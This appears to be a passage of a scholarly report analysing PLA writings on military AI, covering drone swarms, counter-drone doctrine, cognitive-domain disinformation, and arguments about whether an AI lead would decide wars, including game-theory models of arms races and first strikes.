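For years it was unclear how much of this the PLA possessed. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own 2011 dictionary definition of an "AI weapon", one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets. She found reports that China had modified some aircraft to fly by remote control or possibly on their own, perhaps to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences. She warned that nobody can judge a drone's autonomy from its appearance, which makes parades and arms fairs poor evidence.

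### What a group can do that one machine cannot

PLA writers claim that the advantage of swarms goes beyond numbers. In some of the 2023 articles that Takagi read, they describe a network of simple machines as a "collective intelligence" with abilities that no single AI could have. They usually compare swarms to birds or bees. He Ming of the PLA's Army Engineering University and his co-authors review the research behind this comparison in *无人机仿鸟群协同控制发展现状及关键技术* (2024). They regard the rules of flock behaviour as an important way to solve the problem of controlling many drones together.

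Starlings fly as a flock without any bird directing it, an effect scientists call "emergence" (涌现). In the 1980s the American programmer Craig Reynolds simulated realistic flocks by giving each bird three rules: keep a little distance from its neighbours, match their direction, and stay near them. Engineers can give drones similar rules and add others, such as searching where no neighbour is searching.

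A group of drones can do things its members cannot. A drone with a simple antenna might detect the direction of a radar signal but not the distance to the radar. Three drones in different places can combine their readings to locate the radar. The stronger claim that a large enough group acquires judgement its members lack is much less well supported. Rules for flying together don't give the drones a way to judge which radar matters most to the enemy.

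The group's abilities depend on communications. If every drone in a group of 1,000 had to exchange messages with every other, the group would need 499,500 links. Under flocking rules, each drone needs to follow only a few neighbours, so 1,000 drones following seven neighbours each need at most 7,000 links. Jamming weakens the group's ability to coordinate more than its advantage in numbers. If the warship in the earlier example jammed the messages between the 60 drones, they could still overwhelm it, provided they had received their target and time of arrival before launch, but they could no longer share out targets or combine what they detected.

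Wang and Yan seem aware of the problem. They want common data links so that machines from any service can join the same group, and cameras and terrain matching so that a machine can keep operating without outside navigation or communications. The combination is sensible, but every camera and processor raises the price of a machine that commanders are supposed to treat as expendable.

Distance also adds to the price. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, beyond the range of most small battery-powered drones. The PLA would need larger drones or motherships to carry the small ones across, which would give the enemy fewer but more valuable targets.

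Unmanned swarms are also difficult to test. In a Chinese review of test methods, 赵, 于 and colleagues (2024) complain of unclear measures, vague standards and outdated methods. They submitted the review in March 2022, so the methods may have improved since. But the underlying problem is hard to avoid, because an engineer can test one drone thoroughly and still not know how 500 will behave after the enemy has destroyed 100 of them.

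### The 2021 article on countermeasures

In a PLA Daily (解放军报) article of 21 July 2021, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong discuss how to defeat unmanned forces. They compare unmanned attack to a spear and the defence against it to a shield, and think attacking is much cheaper. The attacker can choose among many routes and hide his intentions, while the defender has to mobilize radars, interceptors and electronic warfare units.

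Their evidence on cost is that an American Predator drone sold for about $3 million and an F-22 fighter for about $123 million. The two aircraft do different jobs, and neither is expendable. A better comparison would include the prices of the drone and the weapon used to stop it, as well as the value of the drone's target. Firing a million-dollar missile at a $50,000 drone makes sense if the drone is about to hit a billion-dollar ship, but not if it is over an empty field.

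The defender can use ordinary guns, missiles and fighters. Yang and Gao add lasers, high-power microwaves and jamming, and recommend electronic deception, citing Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011. Against swarms, they advise meeting "groups with groups" (以群反群), using massed aircraft, artillery, air-defence units and armour as well as defending drones. They also advise using other weapons to break up the swarm's structure by destroying its motherships and nodes and cutting its links, because the swarm depends on them. If one large aircraft carries 60 small drones across the strait, a single missile can stop them all by hitting the aircraft before they separate.

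One of their examples, the drone swarm squadron that Britain's Royal Air Force formed in April 2020, is doubtful. They present it as a defence against drones, but the British government had announced the project as a way to confuse and overwhelm enemy air defences.

Yang and Gao write that every defence has gaps and no means of attack always succeeds, and they expect mixed forces of people and machines to remain the most effective for a long time. They also insist that drones depend on the rest of the armed forces. In Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israeli drones tricked Syrian crews into switching on their radars, but this would have achieved little if Israel had not had missiles ready to home in on the radar signals. The missiles destroyed more than ten air-defence sites.

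In 2026 the PLA was still teaching its commanders how to respond to drone swarms. In *"招架之功"与"还手之力"*, a PLA Daily article of 16 September, Zhang Xicheng describes an exercise in which a commander ordered his troops to hide from an approaching swarm until the attack was over. The umpires judged this a mistake because he had a way to survive but no way to hit back. Zhang wants units to regroup when the enemy destroys a key position and to find another route when it cuts a link. He says they must also recognize enemy attempts to penetrate the cognitive domain.

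### Persuasion and deception

PLA writers hope that action in the cognitive domain will let the PLA win with little or no fighting. Many of the 2023 articles that Takagi read recommend similar methods, some of them taken from online advertising. Operators collect data on what people read, buy and say online to work out what different groups fear or want. They then produce messages, pictures and fake videos for each group and get recommendation algorithms to spread them. Large language models can help them analyse public opinion and write the disinformation. The articles compare information to ammunition that has to match its target.

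With AI, most of these steps take far less work. A small team can now produce more messages in a day than a large one once wrote in a year, and in the everyday language of its audience. But AI helps much less with getting people who believe a message to surrender. A campaign against Taiwan would have to persuade enough people to give up just when the threat of attack made them most suspicious of anything that might come from China. In March 2022, a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to lay down their arms. He quickly denounced it, and it had no visible effect on the fighting. Better forgeries might take longer to discredit, though a government that expects them can warn its people in advance.

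Deceiving commanders is a narrower and more credible aim than changing what millions of people believe about their country's future. Armies have always tried to deceive each other, and a deception has to fool only a few people for a short time. According to Pollpeter and Kerrigan, Chinese writers want to falsify, block or manipulate an enemy's data so that he reacts slowly and misjudges the situation. If his staff relies on AI to sort its reports, false data could mislead him without any propaganda reaching him.

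PLA writers sometimes stretch the idea of cognitive attack too far, using it to cover attacks that affect machines, not people's minds. During a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of the 13 drones. One PLA writer cites this as a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain".

Others predict direct control of the brain. Two writers in the CNA sample suggest using electroencephalography (EEG) to "inject" thoughts into a person. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp and cannot insert thoughts. Another writer repeats reports from unnamed media that the US military used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make Iraqi insurgents surrender. These claims show that PLA-affiliated newspapers do not always check the technology in their theory articles.

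### Takagi's reading of 2022 and his later count

Takagi, in *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022), argued that the core of intelligentized warfare was direct control of the enemy's will, and that most American analysts had overlooked this. He reasoned that conquering Taiwan by invasion would be difficult and costly and might bring the United States into a long war, so Beijing would find it very attractive to subdue Taiwan by influencing the minds of its leaders and citizens. He added that China already had the personal data for such a campaign, including records on 21.5 million people stolen from the US government's personnel office.

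His main example comes from a book by Pang Hongliang, one of the first Chinese writers on intelligentized warfare. In it, a tiny unmanned machine, perhaps disguised as a small animal, enters the room of a president or commander. It threatens the leader or his family, or projects demands in text, voice or pictures, until he gives in. Meanwhile, disinformation prepares the public to accept his change of policy.

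This plan relies mostly on intimidation, and the machine would be needed mainly to get past the guards. The plan would work only if the leader kept the threat secret and stayed in office. If he told his colleagues, they could move him or transfer his authority, and the threat might make them more determined to resist.

Takagi acknowledged that Pang's book was not an official plan, but wrote that Xi had officially adopted the theory Pang had been studying. That claim is the weakest step in his argument. The 2019 white paper's one clause on intelligentized warfare used Pang's term but did not mention controlling leaders. The definition Takagi quoted, which matches Li Minghai's, puts the cognitive domain last of seven areas of fighting.

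Takagi was also cautious about whether the idea would work. He compared it to the Italian general Giulio Douhet's theory, from the 1920s, that bombing cities would frighten people into demanding peace. He noted that strategic bombing did not make any country surrender in the Second World War. He left open whether AI would turn out like Douhet's bombers or like the tanks that helped Germany defeat France in 1940.

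Takagi's later count of PLA Daily articles is a useful check on his earlier reading. The shares below use the 132 articles on military AI as the total.

| Use of AI | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | 40 | 30% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% |
| Cognitive domain | 14 | 11% |
| Situational awareness | 10 | 8% |

About one in nine articles on the newspaper's theory pages dealt with control of the enemy's will, fewer than would be expected if it were the core of the concept. The 14 articles dealt mainly with influencing the public, and much less with controlling presidents and commanders, which Takagi had emphasized in 2022.

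The count covers only one newspaper in one year, and it measures how often writers discussed a subject, which may differ from how important they thought it was. Specialists in propaganda and psychological warfare may publish elsewhere or keep their work secret. An article about feeding false data to an enemy headquarters could have been counted under "decisions" instead of the cognitive domain. But these gaps would have to be very large for the cognitive domain to be the centre of the concept.

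Takagi has since moderated his view. In *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (2026), he judges that China's most ambitious ideas, such as intimidating leaders and manipulating them directly, "remain largely theoretical", and that it has advanced mainly in practical uses of AI. He also cites Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which reported a sharp rise in Chinese disinformation and automated accounts in 2025. His 2022 article was right that analysts should pay more attention to the cognitive domain, which the Pentagon had left out of its definition of intelligentized warfare, but it was probably wrong to treat that domain as the core of such warfare.

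### Disabling the enemy's system

Drones and disinformation can both help stop an enemy's combat system (体系) from working, which was a PLA aim before it began to write much about AI. PLA theorists see war as a contest between these systems, each made up of sensors, headquarters, weapons, supplies and the links between them. They believe a side can win by disabling the enemy's system even if most of the enemy's forces survive. Iida notes that the Academy of Military Science's 2013 textbook already described future wars in which cyberattacks and other non-physical means would paralyse an enemy's chain of command.

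Gao Congcong (2026) gives an example in *抓住体系作战的"对接窗口"*, which PLA Daily published on 23 November. In an air force exercise, the red side lost despite having clearly better equipment. Its individual results were not bad, but its forces at the front and in the rear kept missing what Gao calls "docking windows" (对接窗口), the short periods when one unit has to connect with another. For example, jamming has to start while the aircraft it protects are moving, and a scout's report has to arrive while the strike force can still use it.

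Gao does not name the unit or say how often the exercise was repeated, so the example is more an illustration than a test. If the account is right, better AI in each aircraft would not have saved the red side unless it also improved the coordination. Gao wants staffs to use AI to plan the sequence of actions in advance, but relies on regular training to give troops a kind of "muscle memory" for the moment itself.

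An attacker can try to make the enemy miss his chances to act. He Yang, Xu Kun and Liu Xueyong (2026) apply this to command posts in *智能化手段重塑指挥节点击破逻辑*, a PLA Daily article of 28 July. They write that the purpose of an attack is to stop the post from making and passing on decisions, and that destroying the building is only one way to do it. A small weapon that hits the right part could have as much effect as a heavy one.

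Wang and Yan combine drones with operations in the cognitive domain to cause physical damage, suppress information and confuse the enemy's mind. Against Taiwan's air defences, a swarm could locate the radars and make the defenders use up their missiles, while false signals led commanders to fire at decoys. Taiwan might then be unable to defend itself even if it still had most of its launchers.

Paralysing an enemy without destroying his forces works best when his systems have few backups. If an attack has an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one radar, a missile battery that depends on a single radar has the same chance of losing its radar coverage. If the battery can use any of four radars, and each survives or fails independently, the chance of losing all four is 41 per cent. An enemy who keeps spare radars and lets junior officers act without orders is much harder to paralyse, and the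 attacker may have to destroy his forces after all.

The PLA's own system could fail in the same way. *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, PLA Daily, 12 November 2026) proposes letting many small units make their own decisions under shared rules, so that they can coordinate without a central headquarters. It also warns that one failed node can bring down a closely connected system, and that an enemy could cause such a failure with poisoned data or a cyberattack. It recommends spreading functions across many platforms and using AI to detect and isolate faults quickly. The AI would then have to judge whether a drone that disagrees with the rest of its swarm has broken down, is under enemy control or has detected something the others missed. If it isolated drones too readily, the AI itself would break up the swarm.

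## Whether an AI lead was said to decide wars

PLA writers expect faster decisions, unmanned forces and attacks on the enemy's combat system to favour the side with better AI. Some of them go further and say or imply that AI will be decisive. That could mean any of three things:

- A force needs AI to avoid defeat.
- Better AI is enough to win battles against a comparable force.
- Better AI is enough to secure lasting dominance over a rival state.

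A Chinese officer can call AI vital without believing that the side with more of it wins. Ammunition, for example, is vital because an army that runs out of it will probably lose, but many armies have lost with plenty left.

### Warnings about falling behind

In the best-known Chinese warning, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi said in March 2017, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" He was describing the penalty for failing to adopt a new technology. He did not promise victory to everyone who adopted it, which would be impossible if both sides in a war did so.

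Dong Jianmin gave a fuller argument in China National Defense News on 13 February 2019. In Iida's summary, Dong says that people cannot take in so much fast-changing information about a battle, so decisions that rely on commanders alone come too late to be useful. A force therefore needs a system that prompts its commanders with up-to-date analysis. This part of his argument shows only that an army without AI would be too slow, although his title makes what sounds like one of the stronger claims, that future wars will be fought to capture "the dominance of intelligence".

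PLA writers call the danger a "generation gap" (代差). The term comes from sorting weapons into generations, and it implies a difference that larger numbers cannot make up. In 1991, American tank crews with thermal sights often hit Iraqi tanks before the Iraqis could see them. More tanks of the same type would have helped the Iraqis little.

Kania traces the fear to the PLA's failure to keep pace with information technology. She found that PLA writers measured their progress against the United States, the "powerful adversary" (强敌), and worried about a "technological surprise attack" if the PLA fell behind again. Xi has told the PLA to close the gap as quickly as possible.

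Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, write in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* that AI has opened a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap and perhaps find methods that overturn the existing rules of war. They do not expect China to overcome its lag in the short term, partly because of American restrictions on technology. In the meantime, they say, the PLA could concentrate on a few kinds of operation or combine its existing equipment in new ways.

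PLA writers who fear a generation gap in AI assume that a big enough lead wins battles, as it did in the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, Iraq was behind in sensors, aircraft, training and much else, and these writers have not shown that a lead in AI alone would open a gap that large.

### Mastery of intelligence

The second claim appears most clearly in writing about "mastery of intelligence" (制智权), meaning superiority in machine intelligence and in combining people with machines. PLA writers modelled the term on command of the air (制空权) and command of the sea (制海权). Puranen and Kukkola explain that in Chinese theory each form of war has its own kind of supremacy, which was firepower and manoeuvre in mechanized war and information in informatized war. An intelligentized force still needs good information, but it must also act on it before the enemy does and disrupt the enemy's thinking.

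In PLA Daily on 11 February 2020, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng called mastery of intelligence the "key support" (关键支撑) for a winning advantage in intelligentized war. They said this mastery depends on the usual three resources of data, computing power and algorithms. In their account, these resources link sensors to weapons that receive the plan before or during the attack and correct their aim as they approach the target.

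Li and Zhao expect that, if all this works, the enemy will get stuck in an "endless loop" (无限死循环) of observing and orienting. For example, a naval headquarters might be about to send its ships north when a report arrives that the landing force has turned south. While the staff check it, another report contradicts the first. The headquarters keeps revising its assessment, and the ships stay in port.

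Li and Zhao explain why better data, computing power and algorithms would help in battle, but not how much better a side's AI must be or what happens if the enemy builds the same chain. The endless loop also works only if the enemy will not act on an incomplete picture, and captains with standing orders to attack if they lose contact with headquarters could leave port anyway.

According to Iida, Li Fenglei, the engineer who wrote of "machine-led warfare", similarly thought in 2018 that superiority in algorithms would become the key to victory or defeat. Li Minghai's "algorithm game" rests on the same claim. Iida's English text uses the phrase "game of algorithms" for Li Fenglei's idea, but the Chinese phrase beside it, 算法致胜, is bolder and means something closer to "algorithms bring victory".

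The comparison with command of the air suggests that an AI lead would be decisive in a more limited sense. American aircraft controlled the sky over South Vietnam and Afghanistan, and American forces won most of their battles there, but the United States achieved its aims in neither war. PLA theorists also expected a force to hold information superiority only for limited periods. They have given no strong reason why mastery of intelligence should last longer.

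Not all PLA writers used the term. Iida cites two PLA Daily articles from 2019 that list what armies will compete to control. Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng expected the priorities to move from information, sea and air to intelligence, space and networks. Two months later, Xu Yan and Fu Wanjuan listed information, the electromagnetic spectrum, cyberspace and psychology, but not intelligence, though they were writing about informatized war. Wang Dongnan wrote, on the same newspaper page as Li and Zhao's article, that many factors decide victory and that there are different ways to win.

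### Claims of lasting dominance

Few Chinese military writers say outright that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance. Wang Li, of the China Electronics Technology Group, came closest in *Science & Technology Review* in 2017. In Iida's summary, Wang says that the first power to make a technological breakthrough can dictate the rules of war and stay dominant in future wars. Wang's employer makes military electronics, so it would benefit if the PLA believed this. Wang also thought that AI would change informatized war gradually, which makes it harder to see how one breakthrough could bring lasting dominance.

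The National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* is a more authoritative source. Puranen and Kukkola cite it for the idea that China could leap from a trailing to a leading position in military AI. They add that numerous Chinese scholars, and possibly the PLA's leaders, believe a first mover could challenge American dominance even if only a small share of its forces were intelligentized. They cite only one page of the textbook for this passage, which is weak evidence of what numerous scholars believe. The belief they describe is also weaker than a claim that the first mover would become dominant itself.

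Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese military authors cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will "rule the world", along with American strategy documents, to argue that an arms race has begun. Their use of the remark is good evidence that they worry about what other governments believe, but weaker evidence that they believe it themselves.

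Lasting dominance over the United States would also require a way to counter its nuclear weapons. Chinese civilian scholars disagree about how AI affects these weapons. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI strengthens great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear stability intact, which helps preserve a fragile balance. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a 2024 paper on AI in American strategy, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because the technology is hard to trace and spreads easily. But a technology that spreads easily is unlikely to keep one country dominant, so neither paper supports the third claim.

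| Author | Position | Outlet and date | What AI is decisive for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Guozhi | Lieutenant general, head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission | Remarks as a delegate to the legislature, March 2017 | Avoiding defeat |
| Dong Jianmin | Unknown | China National Defense News, 13 February 2019 | Avoiding defeat |
| Li Fenglei | Engineer at a state missile maker | *Unmanned Systems Technology*, 2018 | Winning battles |
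| Li Minghai | Senior colonel, National Defense University | Articles of early 2019, the first in PLA Daily | Winning battles |
| Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng | Unknown; the newspaper printed no ranks | PLA Daily, 11 February 2020 | Winning battles |
| Wang Li | Researcher at a state electronics company | *Science & Technology Review*, 2017 | Lasting dominance |
| Team under Xiao Tianliang | Lieutenant general, National Defense University | *The Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 | Challenging American dominance |

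A company researcher made the most sweeping of these claims. Of the texts discussed here, the PLA uses only the textbook to teach its senior officers. The textbook describes a chance for China to catch up with and pass the United States, but does not guarantee what would follow.

### Overtaking on the curve

Liu Guozhi paired his warning with a more encouraging image, overtaking on the bend (弯道超车). In Kania's translation, Liu tells the PLA to "seize the opportunity to change paradigms", and a note explains the driving image. Dahm prefers "overtaking on the curve", as does Lee (2023) in *Overtaking on the Curve*, a study of military AI in China for a German university.

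Kania's version explains the strategy, since Liu wanted the PLA to take advantage of a change in the kind of war instead of copying American forces item by item. But it omits the idea of overtaking, which Chinese readers always recognize as an admission of being behind. "Overtaking on the curve" keeps that idea, although English readers may think of a learning curve.

Lee also attributes the phrase to the head of the Science and Technology Commission, but his footnote cites a defence ministry press conference from November 2020. Liu had used the phrase by 2017, so the footnote is probably a mistake. The date matters a little because the PLA did not yet have much AI to show in 2017.

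Dahm explains the idea as turning more tightly than the other drivers when science and technology change direction. The American military's aircraft carriers, satellites and combat experience are like a bigger engine, which keeps a car ahead on a straight road. China would need decades to match them, but they may count for less during such a change.

Dahm found that the Chinese military scholars he cited "uniformly" believed China was well behind the United States in military AI. They often pointed to the Third Offset, and sometimes to Russian progress with unmanned systems, to show how urgent the problem was. His evidence comes mostly from articles from 2019 and early 2020, which he says have the military establishment's tacit endorsement but are far from authoritative guidance. His opening statement that "the Chinese military" believes it is losing therefore goes somewhat beyond his evidence.

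The belief had some basis. Lee cites a 2018 Chinese assessment that the PLA lacked AI tools to process the information its sensors were already collecting. But nobody could measure the gap well. Dahm notes that the Pentagon asked for $841 million for AI in its 2021 budget, about 0.1 per cent of the total, and that this figure excluded AI in other weapons programmes. Chinese spending was even harder to estimate.

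Writers who believe their country is behind have good reason to say that a lead matters a great deal, because this justifies more money and faster reform. They also have good reason to say that the leader can lose it, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. Both claims appear throughout the Chinese articles. The writers may sincerely believe them, but an author in Beijing who privately thought AI was only moderately important would probably write much the same thing.

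The same incentive encourages high estimates of what rivals have. Puranen and Kukkola cite a Chinese forecast that unmanned systems would make up 60 per cent of American forces by 2030 and 30 per cent of Russia's by 2025. These percentages mean little unless the forecaster explains whether a small quadcopter counts the same as a destroyer.

Puranen and Kukkola, who read Chinese sources up to October 2024, found that fear of falling behind the United States still shaped Chinese thinking. They also found Chinese scholars more optimistic than Russian ones, who tended to treat AI as a threat. This may be because a rising power is more likely than a declining one to welcome a change in how wars are fought.

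### "First-class armies design wars"

Chinese military writers also like to say that first-class armies design wars, second-class armies cope with them and third-class armies trail behind. Wu Yongliang used the saying in one of the short statements by military researchers that PLA Daily printed on 1 October 2019, the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic.

"Designing a war" (设计战争) mainly means planning for a future kind of war rather than starting one. Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi set out the steps in PLA Daily on 20 June 2019, and also wanted planners to forecast which wars may happen. They quoted Mao Zedong's 1938 warning that an army that does not forecast can only follow the war around in circles, tied up by it.

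Liu Weiqi's longer article on the subject, published on 7 May 2020, opens with the first part of the saying. Liu divides planning into three periods. Plans for the near future should be detailed, name a specific opponent, and use existing forces. Plans for the middle future can be rougher and rely on the next generation of weapons. For the distant future, planners should imagine how technology might change war and then decide which technology to develop. Liu says that American forces repeatedly simulated the Gulf War and the Iraq War before fighting them.

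A lead in AI could matter most in this part of the Chinese argument, because the side that invents a new way of fighting also chooses equipment to suit it. In the same anniversary issue, Shao Longfei and Dong Xiaowei urged the PLA to seize the initiative while intelligentized war was only beginning. They expected speed to matter more and said time might even become the dominant factor.

But Liu's best example of successful design is the Korean War, in which Chinese troops used night attacks, tunnels and many small battles of annihilation against much better equipped American-led forces. Liu uses the case to show that an army can design methods around its own weaknesses. By this account, a first-class army could have worse technology than its opponent.

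On the same page as Liu's article, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang warned against expecting too much from simulated wars. They wrote that chance plays such a large part in complex military problems that even the average of many simulations may differ greatly from what happens. If they are right, an army can't design the outcome of a war even if it designs its forces and methods. They recommended using simulations to understand a problem and find weaknesses, with less emphasis on predicting the result.

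### The argument in five premises

The strongest Chinese case for an AI lead combines five premises, although no one author sets them all out:

1. AI changes the form of war.
2. The new form rewards better algorithms, data and computing power.
3. The resulting advantage is large.
4. The advantage lasts.
5. A country that starts behind can seize it.

PLA writers argue for the first premise at length, mostly from the history of gunpowder, steam engines and other inventions. Iida found no one in the debate who thought AI would have only a minor effect on the military. The historical argument starts from technologies that did transform war, so it does not establish whether AI will. Poison gas was new, frightening and widely used in the First World War, but PLA theorists do not include a gas age among their forms of war.

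They also argue fairly well for the second premise, laying out steps that a reader can dispute. Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng trace a path from sensors to weapons, and other writers describe how swarms and planning software would use the same resources.

The third premise is mostly an assumption. A navy whose software identifies 95 per cent of enemy ships has better AI than one whose software identifies 90 per cent, but it might win no more battles. The benefit depends on how many missiles the navy has, how far they fly and whether the enemy has moved. The articles rarely compare a gain from AI with a gain from more ammunition or better training. Most PLA writers also hold that people, more than weapons, decide wars, which limits how much they can claim for algorithms. Kania noted in 2017 that even some enthusiasts recognised that AI was not "all powerful".

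Chinese writers give the fourth premise the least support. Wang Li asserts that the first to break through will stay dominant. Li Shihua and his co-authors, whose PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021 gave the figures for the shrinking OODA loop, wrote that "windows of advantage" are fleeting. They meant advantages during a battle, so they do not directly contradict Wang, but a force whose advantage keeps disappearing would have to keep regaining it.

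Some technological leads have lasted much longer than others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years. Its lead in precision strike lasted for decades after 1991, because rivals needed satellites, aircraft and trained staff as well as the bombs. AI has features of both cases, since software and published research spread quickly but chips and military data are harder to obtain. Lee describes the American export controls of October 2022, which aimed to keep advanced chips from China, as a response to fear of Chinese potential. Anyone who claims that dominance would last needs to explain which part of the lead the rival could not copy. Artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, might change the answer, but most of the articles from this period concern narrower systems.

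Chinese writers rely heavily on the image of the bend to support the fifth premise. They have other grounds for hope, such as China's large civilian AI industry. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found several articles that said AI could help the PLA catch up with or surpass the American military. Bassler and Noon describe the same hope of "leapfrog development" in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021). They also think the American and Chinese programmes could end in parity.

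History only partly supports the idea of leapfrogging. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that it made most of Britain's own fleet obsolete. This gave Germany a chance to catch up, since it could start the new race on much more equal terms. But because Britain already had more shipyards and more money to spend on ships, it still had clearly more of the new battleships by 1914.

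The last two premises are in tension. If China can overtake the United States, then an American lead is not permanent, and a later Chinese lead need not be permanent either. PLA writers could avoid the contradiction by saying a lead usually lasts until the form of war changes. That would fit both the long American lead since 1991 and the hope of overtaking now. But then AI would bring dominance only until the next change, and the same writers say forms of war are evolving faster and faster.

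### The prisoner's dilemma

Governments may race for AI because they fear a lead could decide a war, even if it would not. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei wrote in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020 that countries would use military AI before it was reliable, because it could help them seize a strategic advantage and no great power would risk falling behind its rivals. They called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (囚徒困境), the game theory term for a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

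Xu and Yang gave no numbers, but a simple example illustrates the reasoning. Two countries, A and B, can each wait until their AI is reliable or rush it into service. Suppose a country gains 2 points for taking the lead, loses 2 for falling behind, and loses 1 for rushing because of accidents and faulty weapons. If both make the same choice, neither gains a lead. Each box lists A's result first and B's second.

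| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A rushes** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B waits, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by waiting. If B rushes, A loses 1 by rushing and 2 by waiting. So A should rush in either case, and B should do the same. Each ends up with −1, although each would have had 0 if both had waited.

The dilemma depends on how the harm from rushing (*c*) compares with the value of a lead (*g*) and the harm from falling behind (*l*). Rushing alone gives *g* − *c* instead of 0, and rushing against a rival who also rushes gives −*c* instead of −*l*. Rushing is therefore the better choice in both cases only if *c* is smaller than both *g* and *l*.

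If a lead is worth only half a point but falling behind still loses a country 2 points, each country should do whatever its rival does, whether that is waiting or rushing. Two governments that trusted each other, or could inspect each other's programmes, would then have no reason to race. If falling behind also loses only half a point, each should wait whatever the other does. The third premise therefore matters for peace as well as for war, because exaggerated claims about an AI lead can turn a manageable rivalry into a real prisoner's dilemma.

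The pressure to compete depends on how much governments value a lead, and they may misjudge its value. Xu and Yang's article is therefore evidence that Chinese military writers understood this pressure, but only weak evidence that they thought the winner would dominate. Xu and Yang also gave a reason to doubt that the winner would. They wrote that AI is much harder to track and control than other technologies important to national security, because it consists largely of software and civilian companies keep improving it. This would shorten any lead, but it would also make it harder to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to wait.

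Xu and Yang say that "some countries" may fall into an arms race. They don't name China, but their rule covers every great power and so must include it. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao put more of the responsibility on the United States. They say that American military AI prompts other countries to follow and worsens the rivalry, and that China should prepare its response. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it makes no difference who moves first, because each side would rush anyway.

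### Striking first

Xu and Yang also feared that AI would encourage governments to attack first. They imagined a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war begins, AI locks onto targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers and quickly designs precise strikes against them. A government that waited for its enemy to strike would have very little time to react.

Suppose a leader expects to lose 50 points in a war his own side starts and nothing if there is peace. If the enemy starts the war, he expects to lose 60 points when his forces have time to respond and 100 when they do not. With time to respond, striking first makes sense only if he thinks an enemy attack is more than 83 per cent likely. Without it, the threshold drops to 50 per cent, so he needs much less evidence to start a war even though he is no more aggressive than before.

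This danger can arise even if neither side has better AI, because two equal forces could frighten each other if both could strike very fast. A country could reduce the danger without slowing its enemy down by hiding or protecting its weapons so that a surprise attack would destroy fewer of them.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found other Chinese writers who thought AI would make first strikes easier, including pre-emptive ones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan suggest that the PLA may therefore seek the advantage of moving first in a conflict with the United States. They add that the PLA's strategy of "active defense", despite its name, has a strong offensive side that includes first strikes. The PLA may seek that advantage, but Xu and Yang present the temptation to strike first as a risk to strategic stability, so their article is not good evidence that they want the PLA to do it.

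Chinese writers disagree about whether the resulting wars would be easy to contain. In 2018, Pang Hongliang accepted that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to use force, because fewer of their soldiers would die. According to Puranen and Kukkola, he thought great powers might fight limited wars mainly with robots, at sea or in deserts, and would find escalation easier to manage. Xu and Yang agreed that cheap machines and low casualties would make war more likely, but they thought an opponent could easily misread what such machines were doing. An underwater drone near a naval base might be gathering information or preparing to attack, and the defenders might respond before they knew which.

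Pang's robot war would be hard to arrange over Taiwan, where about 23 million people live. Both sides would also have to accept losing their machines without attacking the bases, factories and command posts that support them, which Chinese theorists recommend targeting to disable an enemy's system.

Belief in a lasting lead would make this worse. A government that expected its rival's advantage in AI to become permanent would have a reason to fight before that happened. If it expected to catch up, it would do better to wait. The idea of overtaking on the curve may therefore make the PLA more patient, as long as its leaders believe they still have time.

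## Chinese arguments that people decide wars and that AI has limits

PLA writers who expect better algorithms to win wars must reconcile that view with one of the Communist Party's oldest military teachings, that people matter more than weapons. Mao Zedong made this argument in *On Protracted War*, lectures he gave at the party's base in Yan'an in May and June 1938. Japan had taken Beijing, Shanghai and Nanjing the year before, and many Chinese thought its better weapons would decide the war. Mao replied that weapons mattered but that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". He expected a long war in which China's size, population and political will would wear down a better-armed enemy.

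Mao ranked people above weapons as a cause of victory, but he did not dismiss weapons. He said much the same about the atomic bomb in 1946, and the doctrine did not stop the party from acquiring one, which China tested in 1964. An officer today can likewise repeat the doctrine while asking for more money for AI. The doctrine is compatible with the claim that a force needs AI to avoid defeat, but it conflicts with the bolder claim that better AI is enough to beat a comparable force.

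### Three arguments for people

Most of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample of 52 articles thought machines would not completely replace people, and several cited Marxist or Maoist teaching directly.

Some argue that people will still have to invent, design, build and manage AI. This is true, but the PLA cannot use it to decide how much to rely on machines, because the argument fits every possible outcome. Even if a swarm sank a fleet without any officer's involvement, a theorist could credit the victory to people because engineers had made the swarm.

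Li Dapeng and Ma Rongsheng argue that war remains a conflict between people, and that winning means influencing them. A drone cannot surrender or agree to terms. This is a good argument against lasting dominance through AI, because an enemy can lose most of its battles and still refuse to give in. It applies less to the battles themselves, since an admiral whose ships have sunk has lost the battle whatever he believes.

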